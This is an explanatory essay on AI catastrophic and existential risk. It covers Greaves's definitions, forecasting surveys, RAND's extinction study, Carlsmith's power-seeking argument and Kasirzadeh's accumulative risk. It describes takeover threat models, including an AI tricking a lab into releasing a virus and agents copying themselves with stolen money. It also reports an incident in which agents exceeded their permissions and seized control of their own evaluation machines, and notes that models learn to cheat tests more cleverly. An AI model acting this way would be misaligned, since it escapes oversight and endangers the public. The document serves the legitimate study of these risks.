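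The gap is widest for AI. Willis and colleagues listed practical aids to recovery from nuclear war, such as stockpiles of food and medical supplies and plans to keep a government working. For AI, they marked the whole category of response and recovery "not applicable" because they were too uncertain about how a catastrophe would unfold and what it would leave behind.

### AI systems that could cause a catastrophe without taking over

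Much early discussion of dangerous AI concerned systems with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala added a lower threshold, which he called a major strategic advantage. An AI system has one if it is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala's standard for a catastrophe was 10 million deaths, a figure he took from Bostrom and Ćirković.

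A misaligned system could design a virus and trick a laboratory into releasing it, killing thirty million people before engineers traced the attack and shut down every computer running the system. Such a system would have a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. Because people would still control the power supply, the armed forces and most of the economy, they could stop it and start to recover.

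The capability needed for such an attack depends on the target as well as the attacker. The same system would be less dangerous in a world with good disease surveillance and fast vaccine production, and more dangerous in one where a few badly protected networks ran every hospital. Even convincing evidence that a model couldn't take over the world would therefore not show whether it could kill ten million people.

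A patient, capable system with long-term goals may stay quiet until it has a decisive advantage, since it would have no reason to start a fight it couldn't win. But a system that expected its developers to replace it next month might act now, even at poor odds. A major but limited advantage could also grow, since an attack that disabled governments could give the attacker time to gain control of much more.

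### Separate forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe and extinction separately in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term political and economic events. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that reduced the human population to below 5,000.

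| Median forecast, by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Dividing the lower row by the upper gives a rough idea of how likely these forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 25% for the specialists and about 18% for the superforecasters. The groups therefore differed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how bad it would get. These percentages are only approximate because a ratio of two medians need not match the typical person's ratio.

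The remaining 75% or 82% cannot be read as the share of recoverable catastrophes, because the extinction question left out permanent losses short of extinction. An AI-run dictatorship that killed a billion people and lasted forever would count only as a catastrophe. A disaster that killed 200 million people would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction, although it lies well inside the global band used here.

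Surveys of AI researchers have reached many more people with less precise questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In one question, they asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and to divide a total probability of 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market about the next survey, reproduces the question's wording.

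Each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions were whether future AI advances would cause it at any time, whether they would cause it within the next 100 years, and whether it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% on every question except one, where it was 10%.

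None of these questions is specifically about disasters from which humanity recovers. A respondent who expected AI to cause a war with a billion deaths and then a century of prosperity might have chosen "on balance bad", "more or less neutral" or even "on balance good". The survey is more informative about permanent disaster, since three of its four questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which together are close to the existential band.

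The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers political harm. It reports forecasts of how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will classify as authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, are now. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same. If AI progress is rapid, however, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change could deprive hundreds of millions of people of their political rights without killing anyone, and the forecast doesn't cover whether they would regain those rights.

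### Reasons to distrust the numbers

Forecasters have very little evidence for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Geologists can date craters, so Willis and colleagues can estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres wide strikes roughly once every 10 million years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80%, even though the weapons have existed for decades. For AI, the same study found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling of either likelihood or consequences. Bostrom and Ćirković had argued against studying only risks that can be measured precisely, since researchers would then ignore many of the largest ones. That is a good reason to estimate the risks from AI, even though the estimates may be inaccurate.

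Informed people also disagree by several orders of magnitude. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of non-zero estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from below one in a million to 37%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade one another, yet the two groups barely moved closer together. The median of such answers mostly reflects how many people from each group took part. Forecasters' records on questions that resolve within a year or two may not help much in judging their estimates for 2100, because nobody has yet been able to build a record on questions that far ahead.

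The wording of a question can affect estimates as much as the respondents' expertise. In the AI Impacts survey, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but the median was 10% when the question asked only about these outcomes resulting from a loss of control of advanced AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause them. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the gap. But the narrower question also described a specific cause, which tends to make an outcome seem more likely.

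Summaries can also distort forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader who checked the full report objected that the summary had probably misreported the answers to that question. It is safer to read the question that the experts answered before using such a figure.

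A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the answers suggest researchers are not concerned about this threat. But the team asked only about each researcher's greatest worry, and a researcher who names disinformation may still think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

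## Existential catastrophes

An existential catastrophe permanently takes away most of what humanity could have become. A brutal worldwide dictatorship would be one if it lasted as long as humanity does, even if it took power without killing anyone. If a pandemic killed 99% of humanity but the survivors eventually rebuilt, it would not be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore reject the death toll as a measure of existential severity.

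Permanence matters so much because the future could be very long. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that most of the harm in these cases falls on people who live after the event or who never get to live at all. A tyranny that lasted ten thousand years, rather than twenty, would span about four hundred generations.

### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition would cover only human extinction, but even that needs qualifying. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It would also be no loss if our descendants gradually evolved into a new species, or if they left an uninhabitable Earth and lived equally well elsewhere. Greaves therefore refines the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient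 life".

This definition is still too narrow for most researchers. It leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors farm at subsistence level forever, and a climate so damaged that the Earth can never again feed more than a small population. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found no consensus on the exact definition of existential risk, but found only one author who limits it to extinction.

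Most of the broader definitions refer to potential. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he specified that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in 2020 to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He left out extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

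In 2015, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had defined an existential catastrophe differently, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of all the ways the future could go, weighted by their probability. An event can meet this definition by making good futures much less likely, even if no future becomes impossible.

### Kinds of existential catastrophe

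Bostrom's 2002 paper also divided these outcomes into four categories, named after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. In one of his examples, people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

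The other three categories depend on whether humanity reaches "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings whose abilities and lifespans technology has greatly extended. In a crunch, human life continues but can never reach that stage. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but realises only an extremely narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses all or almost all of what we value.

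Later discussions tend to use plainer names, which fit Bostrom's categories only roughly:

| Kind | What happens | Closest category in Bostrom's 2002 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain | Bang, if it is sudden |
| Unrecoverable collapse | People survive but never rebuild an advanced civilization | Crunch |
| Permanent stagnation | Civilization survives but never develops much further | Crunch |
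| Lock-in of a bad order | Nobody can ever reverse a harmful regime or set of values | Shriek, or a crunch if the regime also blocks technology |
| Vast suffering | Suffering far exceeds all that has existed so far | No category of its own |

Some cases fall between the categories. If birth rates fell for five hundred years until nobody was left, the extinction would be too slow to count as a bang, and there would be no posthuman civilization to end in a whimper. The categories also overlap a lot. For example, a regime that forbids all new technology causes stagnation through lock-in.

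Sienicki and Sienicki reduce the list to three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent human disempowerment. In the third, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it, though people could still be numerous and rich. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, since people could hand over decisions gradually.

#### Futures of vast suffering

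Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor defined suffering risks in 2017 as risks of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far (quoted in Vold and Harris). Some definitions of existential risk include these outcomes, but the two ideas differ. Extinction would end human suffering, and a suffering catastrophe could happen while humans prospered, for example if people ran trillions of conscious computer programs in miserable conditions without knowing or caring that the programs could suffer.

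A future in which humanity survives can be worse than extinction. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 units now and would be 0 if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A permanent dictatorship with few pleasures might be worth 5 units. A future in which misery outweighs everything good could be worth minus 50, a loss of 150 units, which is 1.5 times the loss from extinction.

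Permanence is a poor test of existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a sadist who, in this century, creates an astronomical number of people who live in unrelieved torture and have no descendants. After 2200 the world returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value is as large as that from extinction, but it isn't permanent in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's definition would exclude the case, and on the working scale it would be a global catastrophe, in the same band as a pandemic that kills two million people. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and is willing to exclude it to keep the term focused on dangers people worry about. That seems reasonable for most purposes, but it makes the boundary between the two highest bands unsuitable for ranking outcomes if one's main concern is suffering.

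### Greaves's analysis

An event can look like an existential catastrophe when it happens and turn out not to be one. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of AI and seems almost certain to last forever. Greaves asks whether the definition should depend on what actually follows (an "ex post" definition) or on what one could expect at the time (an "ex ante" definition).

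If whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what actually follows, nobody living under the regime can be sure that the takeover was one, only that it probably was. Another problem is that trivial events can have enormous consequences. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of their day, and so perhaps which children are born and who becomes a dictator a century later. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not disastrous, because you couldn't have foreseen it, and refusing to help could just as easily have had the same result.

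She prefers a definition based on expected value. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

where E(now) is the expected value of the future before taking C into account, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The number α sets how large a fraction of the future's value must be lost. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too.

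She applies the formula to a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a roughly 1% chance that people will overthrow it. As a made-up example, suppose the future is worth 100 units before the takeover and 0 after extinction. If the regime lasts, the future is worth 5, and if people overthrow it, 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The loss is about 94 units out of 100, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%. If the chance of escape were 30%, the expected value would be 33.5 and the loss 66.5, which is enough if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

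#### Expected value or potential

The possibility of escape is also a problem for definitions based on potential. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, the takeover doesn't reduce it, because people might yet escape and reach that future. Hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Greaves notes that a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity atom for atom.

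Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity always chose the best course of action, but this definition would miss many of the catastrophes that worry people, which are catastrophes because humanity wouldn't choose that course. Greaves concludes that potential has to take account of how likely different futures are, which makes it amount to expected value. Bostrom's and Ord's wording still works if "destroyed" potential can include potential that has become very unlikely to be fulfilled.

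#### Whose probabilities

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different evidence assign different probabilities. In an example Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. Intuitively, the takeover is the catastrophe, and the later discovery that the regime is permanent would only be terrible news.

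The obvious way to calculate E(C) is conditioning, which updates people's current probabilities on the information that C has happened. This gives a different answer. Suppose people put the chance that the regime is permanent at 10%. With the same values as before, the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5, or 90.5 units. Once they have the proof, it is about 5. The discovery reduces expected value by 94%, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even though it does not change the regime.

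Greaves solves this by considering only what the event would cause, an operation called counterfactual imaging. Finding the proof doesn't make the regime permanent, so the calculation leaves the 10% unchanged, and the discovery no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. The takeover still counts, but the calculation must use probabilities from before it happened. Someone who already knows about a takeover has included it in their estimate of the future, so it can't lower that estimate again.

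An alternative is to use the objective chances that historians and political scientists might talk about. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even", and it makes sense to ask whether he was right. The chance that the secret regime will last is close to 100% from the day of the takeover, whatever anyone believes. But a chance of this kind depends on how one describes the world. Describing it in terms of psychology, economics or chemistry could give different chances, and it isn't clear which should count. For this reason, Greaves leans towards probabilities based on evidence, though she doesn't think the matter is settled.

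### Four hard cases

Suppose a war kills 99% of the world's population, or about 7.9 billion people, and the 80 million survivors rebuild over the next thousand years. In hindsight, the war was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Under Greaves's formula, however, it could have counted as existential at the time. Suppose the survivors had only a 20% chance of full recovery, and the future would be worth 100 units with full recovery and 2 without it. Its expected value after the war would be about 22 units, and the war would count as existential if α is 50%. Greaves would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that raises expected value about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it.

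Sienicki and Sienicki strictly distinguish outcomes from probabilities. In their view, a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't make a collapse irreversible, just as a low chance of survival isn't extinction. The working scale uses the same distinction. The expected-value definition is more useful to someone deciding beforehand how much to spend on preventing the war.

The definitions differ more deeply over a world in which nobody dies but AI systems hold all power permanently. These systems might provide excellent medicine, housing and entertainment, and elections might continue but no longer affect anything important. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as permanent disempowerment if people have no realistic way to take back control. Relying on AI doesn't qualify if people can still replace the systems or change their objectives, because they then still have influence. Greaves's formula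 doesn't include power, so whether this world is a catastrophe under it depends on how good the lives in it are, how likely the systems are to keep providing for people, and whether self-government has value beyond the comforts it brings. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that their classification also involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

Greaves thinks that the replacement of humans by AI systems need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors are intelligent and sentient and have valuable lives of their own. The same might be true of machines without feelings, if they created large numbers of other beings who lived well. The working scale counts all cases of human extinction as existential catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki do too, on the assumption that extinction would end humanity's prospects. They add that anyone who allows successors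 to carry on those prospects would have to define what counts as continuity.

A lot depends on how the replacement happens. It might wrong nobody if people chose to have fewer children over several centuries, but it would be an atrocity on any view if machines killed eight billion people, however well the machines lived afterwards. It also matters whether the successors feel anything. Suppose their lives would be as good as ours if they did and worthless if they did not. A 50% chance that they felt nothing would then halve the expected value, which is exactly the threshold for someone who sets α at 50%.

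A benevolent regime that nobody can ever remove may still be an existential catastrophe, because nobody could correct its founders' mistakes. Suppose the future is worth 60 units on average without the regime, because it might go very well or very badly, and a reliable 80 with it. The regime then increases expected value and is not a catastrophe, but nobody could be so sure of the 80. If well-meaning rulers in 1800 had fixed their moral views forever, women might still be unable to vote anywhere. An estimate of the regime's value has to include the probability that its founders were wrong about something important. This danger fits Bostrom's category of "shrieks" well, since a pleasant world can still be an extremely narrow part of what was possible. It is less clear whether humanity as a whole is disempowered when a few humans still rule, because Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence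 has to be distributed among people.

### RAND's study of AI and extinction

Extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe whose physical requirements researchers can study without first agreeing on values. In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician were all sceptical that AI could cause human extinction. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

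The team didn't ask whether an AI system would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society wasn't enough. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the three scenarios simulations, but in Vermeer's account the researchers analysed how an AI system might exploit dangers that people already know about:

| Means | Finding | Main obstacle |
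|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would probably not cause extinction | Too few warheads to reach everyone or to irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Changing the climate | Possible with very powerful greenhouse gases, but not with carbon dioxide | Producing enough gas without anyone stopping it |

For nuclear war, the team considered an AI system that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if it aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. In 2002, Bostrom treated all-out nuclear war as an existential risk, partly because nobody could rule out extinction. Vold and Harris think both nuclear war and AI are more likely to cause extinction by making the world unable to support survivors than by killing everyone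 directly.

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, and that an AI system could spread them quickly around the world. The system would then still have to reach the people who had hidden.

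A few hundred megatons of some industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. These gases warm the planet much more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary warming wouldn't be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, because people could move as far as the poles.

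Vermeer says none of this could happen by accident. The team thought an AI system could succeed only if it had extinction as an objective, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded humans to help it and hid what it was doing, and kept working after society had collapsed. They also thought it plausible that someone could build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

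The researchers could not rule out two of the three routes, although they had expected to. A route that is physically possible may still be very unlikely, and the study didn't estimate probabilities. Its conclusion that the attacks would be "immensely challenging" is also hard to apply to a superintelligence, which might find them much easier than people would or use a method nobody has thought of.

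Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once humans had lost control to an AI system, they would probably never regain it, so the system could take as long as it liked to find the last survivors. It could also order some people to kill others, as many regimes have done with simple weapons. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated communities, but it assumes that the system has already taken permanent control of the world. By then an existential catastrophe would probably have happened, whether or not anyone had died. A proof that AI couldn't kill every human would therefore not rule out collapse or lock-in.

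### Objections to the concept

#### Contested values

Whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's potential is taken to be. In Bostrom's 2002 classification, a peaceful farming civilization that lasts a million years without ever reaching posthumanity has suffered a crunch, though many people would call it a success. *Endgame Philosophy* criticizes Bostrom for being too attached to his selective criteria for what is "truly existential", and attributes the field's neglect of research on genocide to a technocratic outlook. It reports 66,809 results for "human extinction" in JSTOR, a database of mostly humanities and social science research, but only a little over 100 for "existential risk". These counts are weak evidence of neglect because they include works that mention a phrase in passing, but they do suggest that a lot of relevant scholarship uses terms other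 than "existential risk".

*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, describes it as relatively small, although it has grown considerably in the past ten years. In a small field, a definition that looks neutral can easily reflect a few people's idea of a good future.

Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe must be, but some moral views don't treat extinction as an enormous loss. If the total welfare of everyone who ever lives is what matters, early extinction is dreadful because it prevents so many good lives. If an outcome can be bad only when it is worse for somebody, it is much less clear that preventing those lives is bad. People who give suffering far more weight than happiness, or who think the harm humans do to animals outweighs the good in human lives, may not regret extinction at all. For them, this benchmark picks out the wrong events,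 and Greaves leaves open what should replace it.

One reply is to make the definition purely descriptive, so that scientists could use it without making any value judgement. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that this might have advantages, but she doubts it would help much. The only purely descriptive definition available is extinction, which is too narrow, and a longer list of bad outcomes would still reflect the values of whoever drew it up, while making those values harder to see.

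A better reply is that people with very different values agree about many of the cases. Someone who doesn't mind extinction may still be horrified by a permanent totalitarian regime. People do disagree about the farming civilization, and calling it a catastrophe on some views is more honest than settling the matter by definition. This reply works much better for brutal outcomes than for comfortable ones, such as a world that AI systems run well.

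#### Vagueness and measurement

Nobody can say exactly how large a "drastic" loss is, or calculate the value of the next million years. Vold and Harris acknowledge that because existential catastrophes are unprecedented, claims about them must rest on theory, and nobody can verify estimates of when or how they might happen. Permanence is especially hard to establish, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask for evidence that the damage was severe and separate evidence of why recovery would remain impossible.

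Greaves thinks that α should stay vague, because the idea it stands for is vague too. Even without an exact threshold, the extinction of humanity next year would clearly qualify as an existential catastrophe and a recession would not. But people often attach precise-looking probabilities to the term, and two forecasters who both say "5%" may have different events in mind.

Breaking the question into parts helps with that. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability of an existential outcome as

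P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

where "catastrophe" means a disaster on the scale of civilization and Q is the chance that humanity gets through such a disaster without extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Take a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a Q of 90%, and a 2% chance that humanity loses its future gradually with no catastrophe at all. The total is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.02, or 3%, and two thirds of it comes from the outcomes that involve no disaster. These figures are invented, and the formula can't supply real ones. But two people who disagree about the total can use it to find out whether they disagree about how likely a disaster is, whether humanity would recover, or whether it could lose its future without one.

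## How smaller catastrophes could grow into larger ones

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) used an expert survey for the United Nations' disaster-risk office to find out which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. It identified only ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, wars between states and disruption of infrastructure. The study treats AI, like climate change, as a process that can create new hazards or amplify existing ones, rather than as one of the ten.

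A smaller AI catastrophe could grow in at least three ways. A single failure could escalate faster than people can contain it. Separate harms could add up until society can't withstand another. Or one disaster could damage the defences that would have stopped the next.

### Escalation of a single failure

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows one kind of failure all the way to an existential catastrophe. It involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would allow them to do. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended may have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps and estimates the probability of each by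 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
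| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth step, at $1 trillion in damage, is already a global catastrophe on the working scale, where that band begins at $100 billion. Carlsmith compares the damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. By his estimates, the chance of an existential catastrophe after that point is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. In nearly all of the other 62% of cases, the power-seeking stops before humanity is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith thinks the world might respond effectively once the damage is this large, but he is far from certain that it would.

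The 38% applies only to disasters that arise in this way. If criminals used an obedient AI system to cause a trillion-dollar blackout, the damage would be just as large, but no power-seeking system would remain to continue the attack. The figure also applies only if safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. His probabilities for the individual steps can't be worked out from the new total, so the 38% reflects only his views in 2021. He was unsure of those too, and when he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. People may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps can make its conclusion look less likely. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the six steps to three and again got about 5%, though by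 then he was used to thinking in terms of the six-step version.

#### Why the damage might keep growing

Unlike radioactive contamination, a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to clean up after it. It could steal money, use it to rent computers, and run more copies of itself, which could then break into more networks. Other AI systems might join in. Some may have behaved well only because their developers would otherwise have caught and corrected them. If the first failure caused enough disruption, these systems would risk less by seeking power themselves.

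Carlsmith doesn't think such escalation is automatic. Factories and laboratories take time to build and are hard to hide. A system can outperform every individual human and still lose to a large organisation with AI systems of its own. Escalation is more likely if AI capabilities are improving quickly, because people then have less time to learn from earlier failures. It is also more likely if safe systems cost more or perform worse than risky ones, because the people trying to contain the damage would be at a disadvantage.

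#### Christiano on the Hugging Face incident

Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, believes this kind of escalation could happen soon. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He said the chance was roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but hoped it would be much lower because they won't build it that way. He added that no quantitative model or set of past cases supports any particular number.

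One of his examples is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that republished Christiano's lectures, the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. The main differences, according to the summary, were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

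The comparison helps researchers understand the early stages of a takeover, which they no longer have to imagine. But the two missing elements account for much of the difference between a break-in and a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each link in a chain from a first failure to an existential outcome needs its own argument, because evidence for one link doesn't automatically support the others. The breach is evidence that AI systems will exceed their permissions, but it is much weaker evidence for Carlsmith's fifth step, in which people still can't stop the systems after suffering a trillion dollars of damage. To estimate how likely that is, researchers would need to know how often agents get as far as these did and what stops them.

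The missing elements may still appear in later incidents, however. According to the same summary, Christiano thinks that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Carlsmith similarly warned in 2021 that a system punished for lying might learn to avoid only the lies that people can detect. A system that treats security measures as obstacles to a high score might come to treat the people who maintain them as obstacles too. That worry is reasonable, but the incident can't confirm it, because this didn't happen there.

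### Accumulation of smaller harms

A larger catastrophe could also grow out of harms that involve no power-seeking. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which a single abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilization. In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

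The standard example of decisive risk is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories, supply chains and power grids, and each gain makes the next one easier. All important infrastructure is connected to it, and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each affect part of society, and the effects run in several directions. For example, a wave of AI-assisted fraud could reduce trust in banks, which would make a financial panic more likely, and the panic would give fraudsters more frightened people to deceive.

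Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035, the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. At first the harms build up separately. People can barely tell fake videos from real ones, and propagandists tailor their messages to individuals. Criminals take over household devices such as refrigerators and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and lose trust in the media and public institutions. Misleading financial products and very fast automated trading destabilise markets.

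Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, the weakened markets crash, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

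The middle of this story is its most convincing part. Stauffer and colleagues identified ten hazards that they thought could escalate globally, including disrupted infrastructure, insecure household devices and international war. They also found that such hazards tend to erode trust and overwhelm established ways of responding. An AI system that slightly worsened several of them at once could do more damage than its effect on any one of them would suggest.

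The end of the scenario is less convincing. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing civilization for good. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a local crisis can become global, but not why the survivors would never rebuild, as an existential catastrophe would require. The same connections can also carry food, equipment and expertise to places that need them.

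Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it makes the model more realistic than the paperclip story. But a realistic model can still be impossible to test. She proposes using computer simulations to refine and validate hers. She also sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less likely than decisive risk. Neither has a well-supported probability estimate, so this isn't evidence that they are equally likely.

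If Kasirzadeh is right about the mechanism, assessing each harm on its own is misleading. An analyst could correctly place the fraud, the surveillance and the market crashes in the lower bands of the working scale and still miss their combined effect. Work on these ordinary problems would then also reduce existential risk, even if that is not its aim.

### Breached defences

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a disaster must get through to kill everyone. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction, for example because some people live in remote places or have stored food. The probability p that a particular risk will cause extinction is

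p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that someone releases a virus designed with AI, a 10% chance that the outbreak then becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that the catastrophe then kills everyone. The probability of extinction is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Halving any of the three factors halves this probability. Reducing the final 1% to 0.5% therefore lowers the probability of extinction as much as reducing the initial 20% to 10%, although the latter looks like a much larger change.

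An earlier disaster can raise all three probabilities at once. Suppose a war has closed laboratories that monitor disease, bankrupted hospitals and used up food reserves. If c is now 30%, g is 40% and e is 5%, the probability of extinction by the virus is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.006, or one in 167. That is thirty times the probability without the war, even though the war itself never came close to killing everyone.

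Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example on a much smaller scale. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. The attack had removed a safety measure at an airport the terrorists hadn't targeted. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

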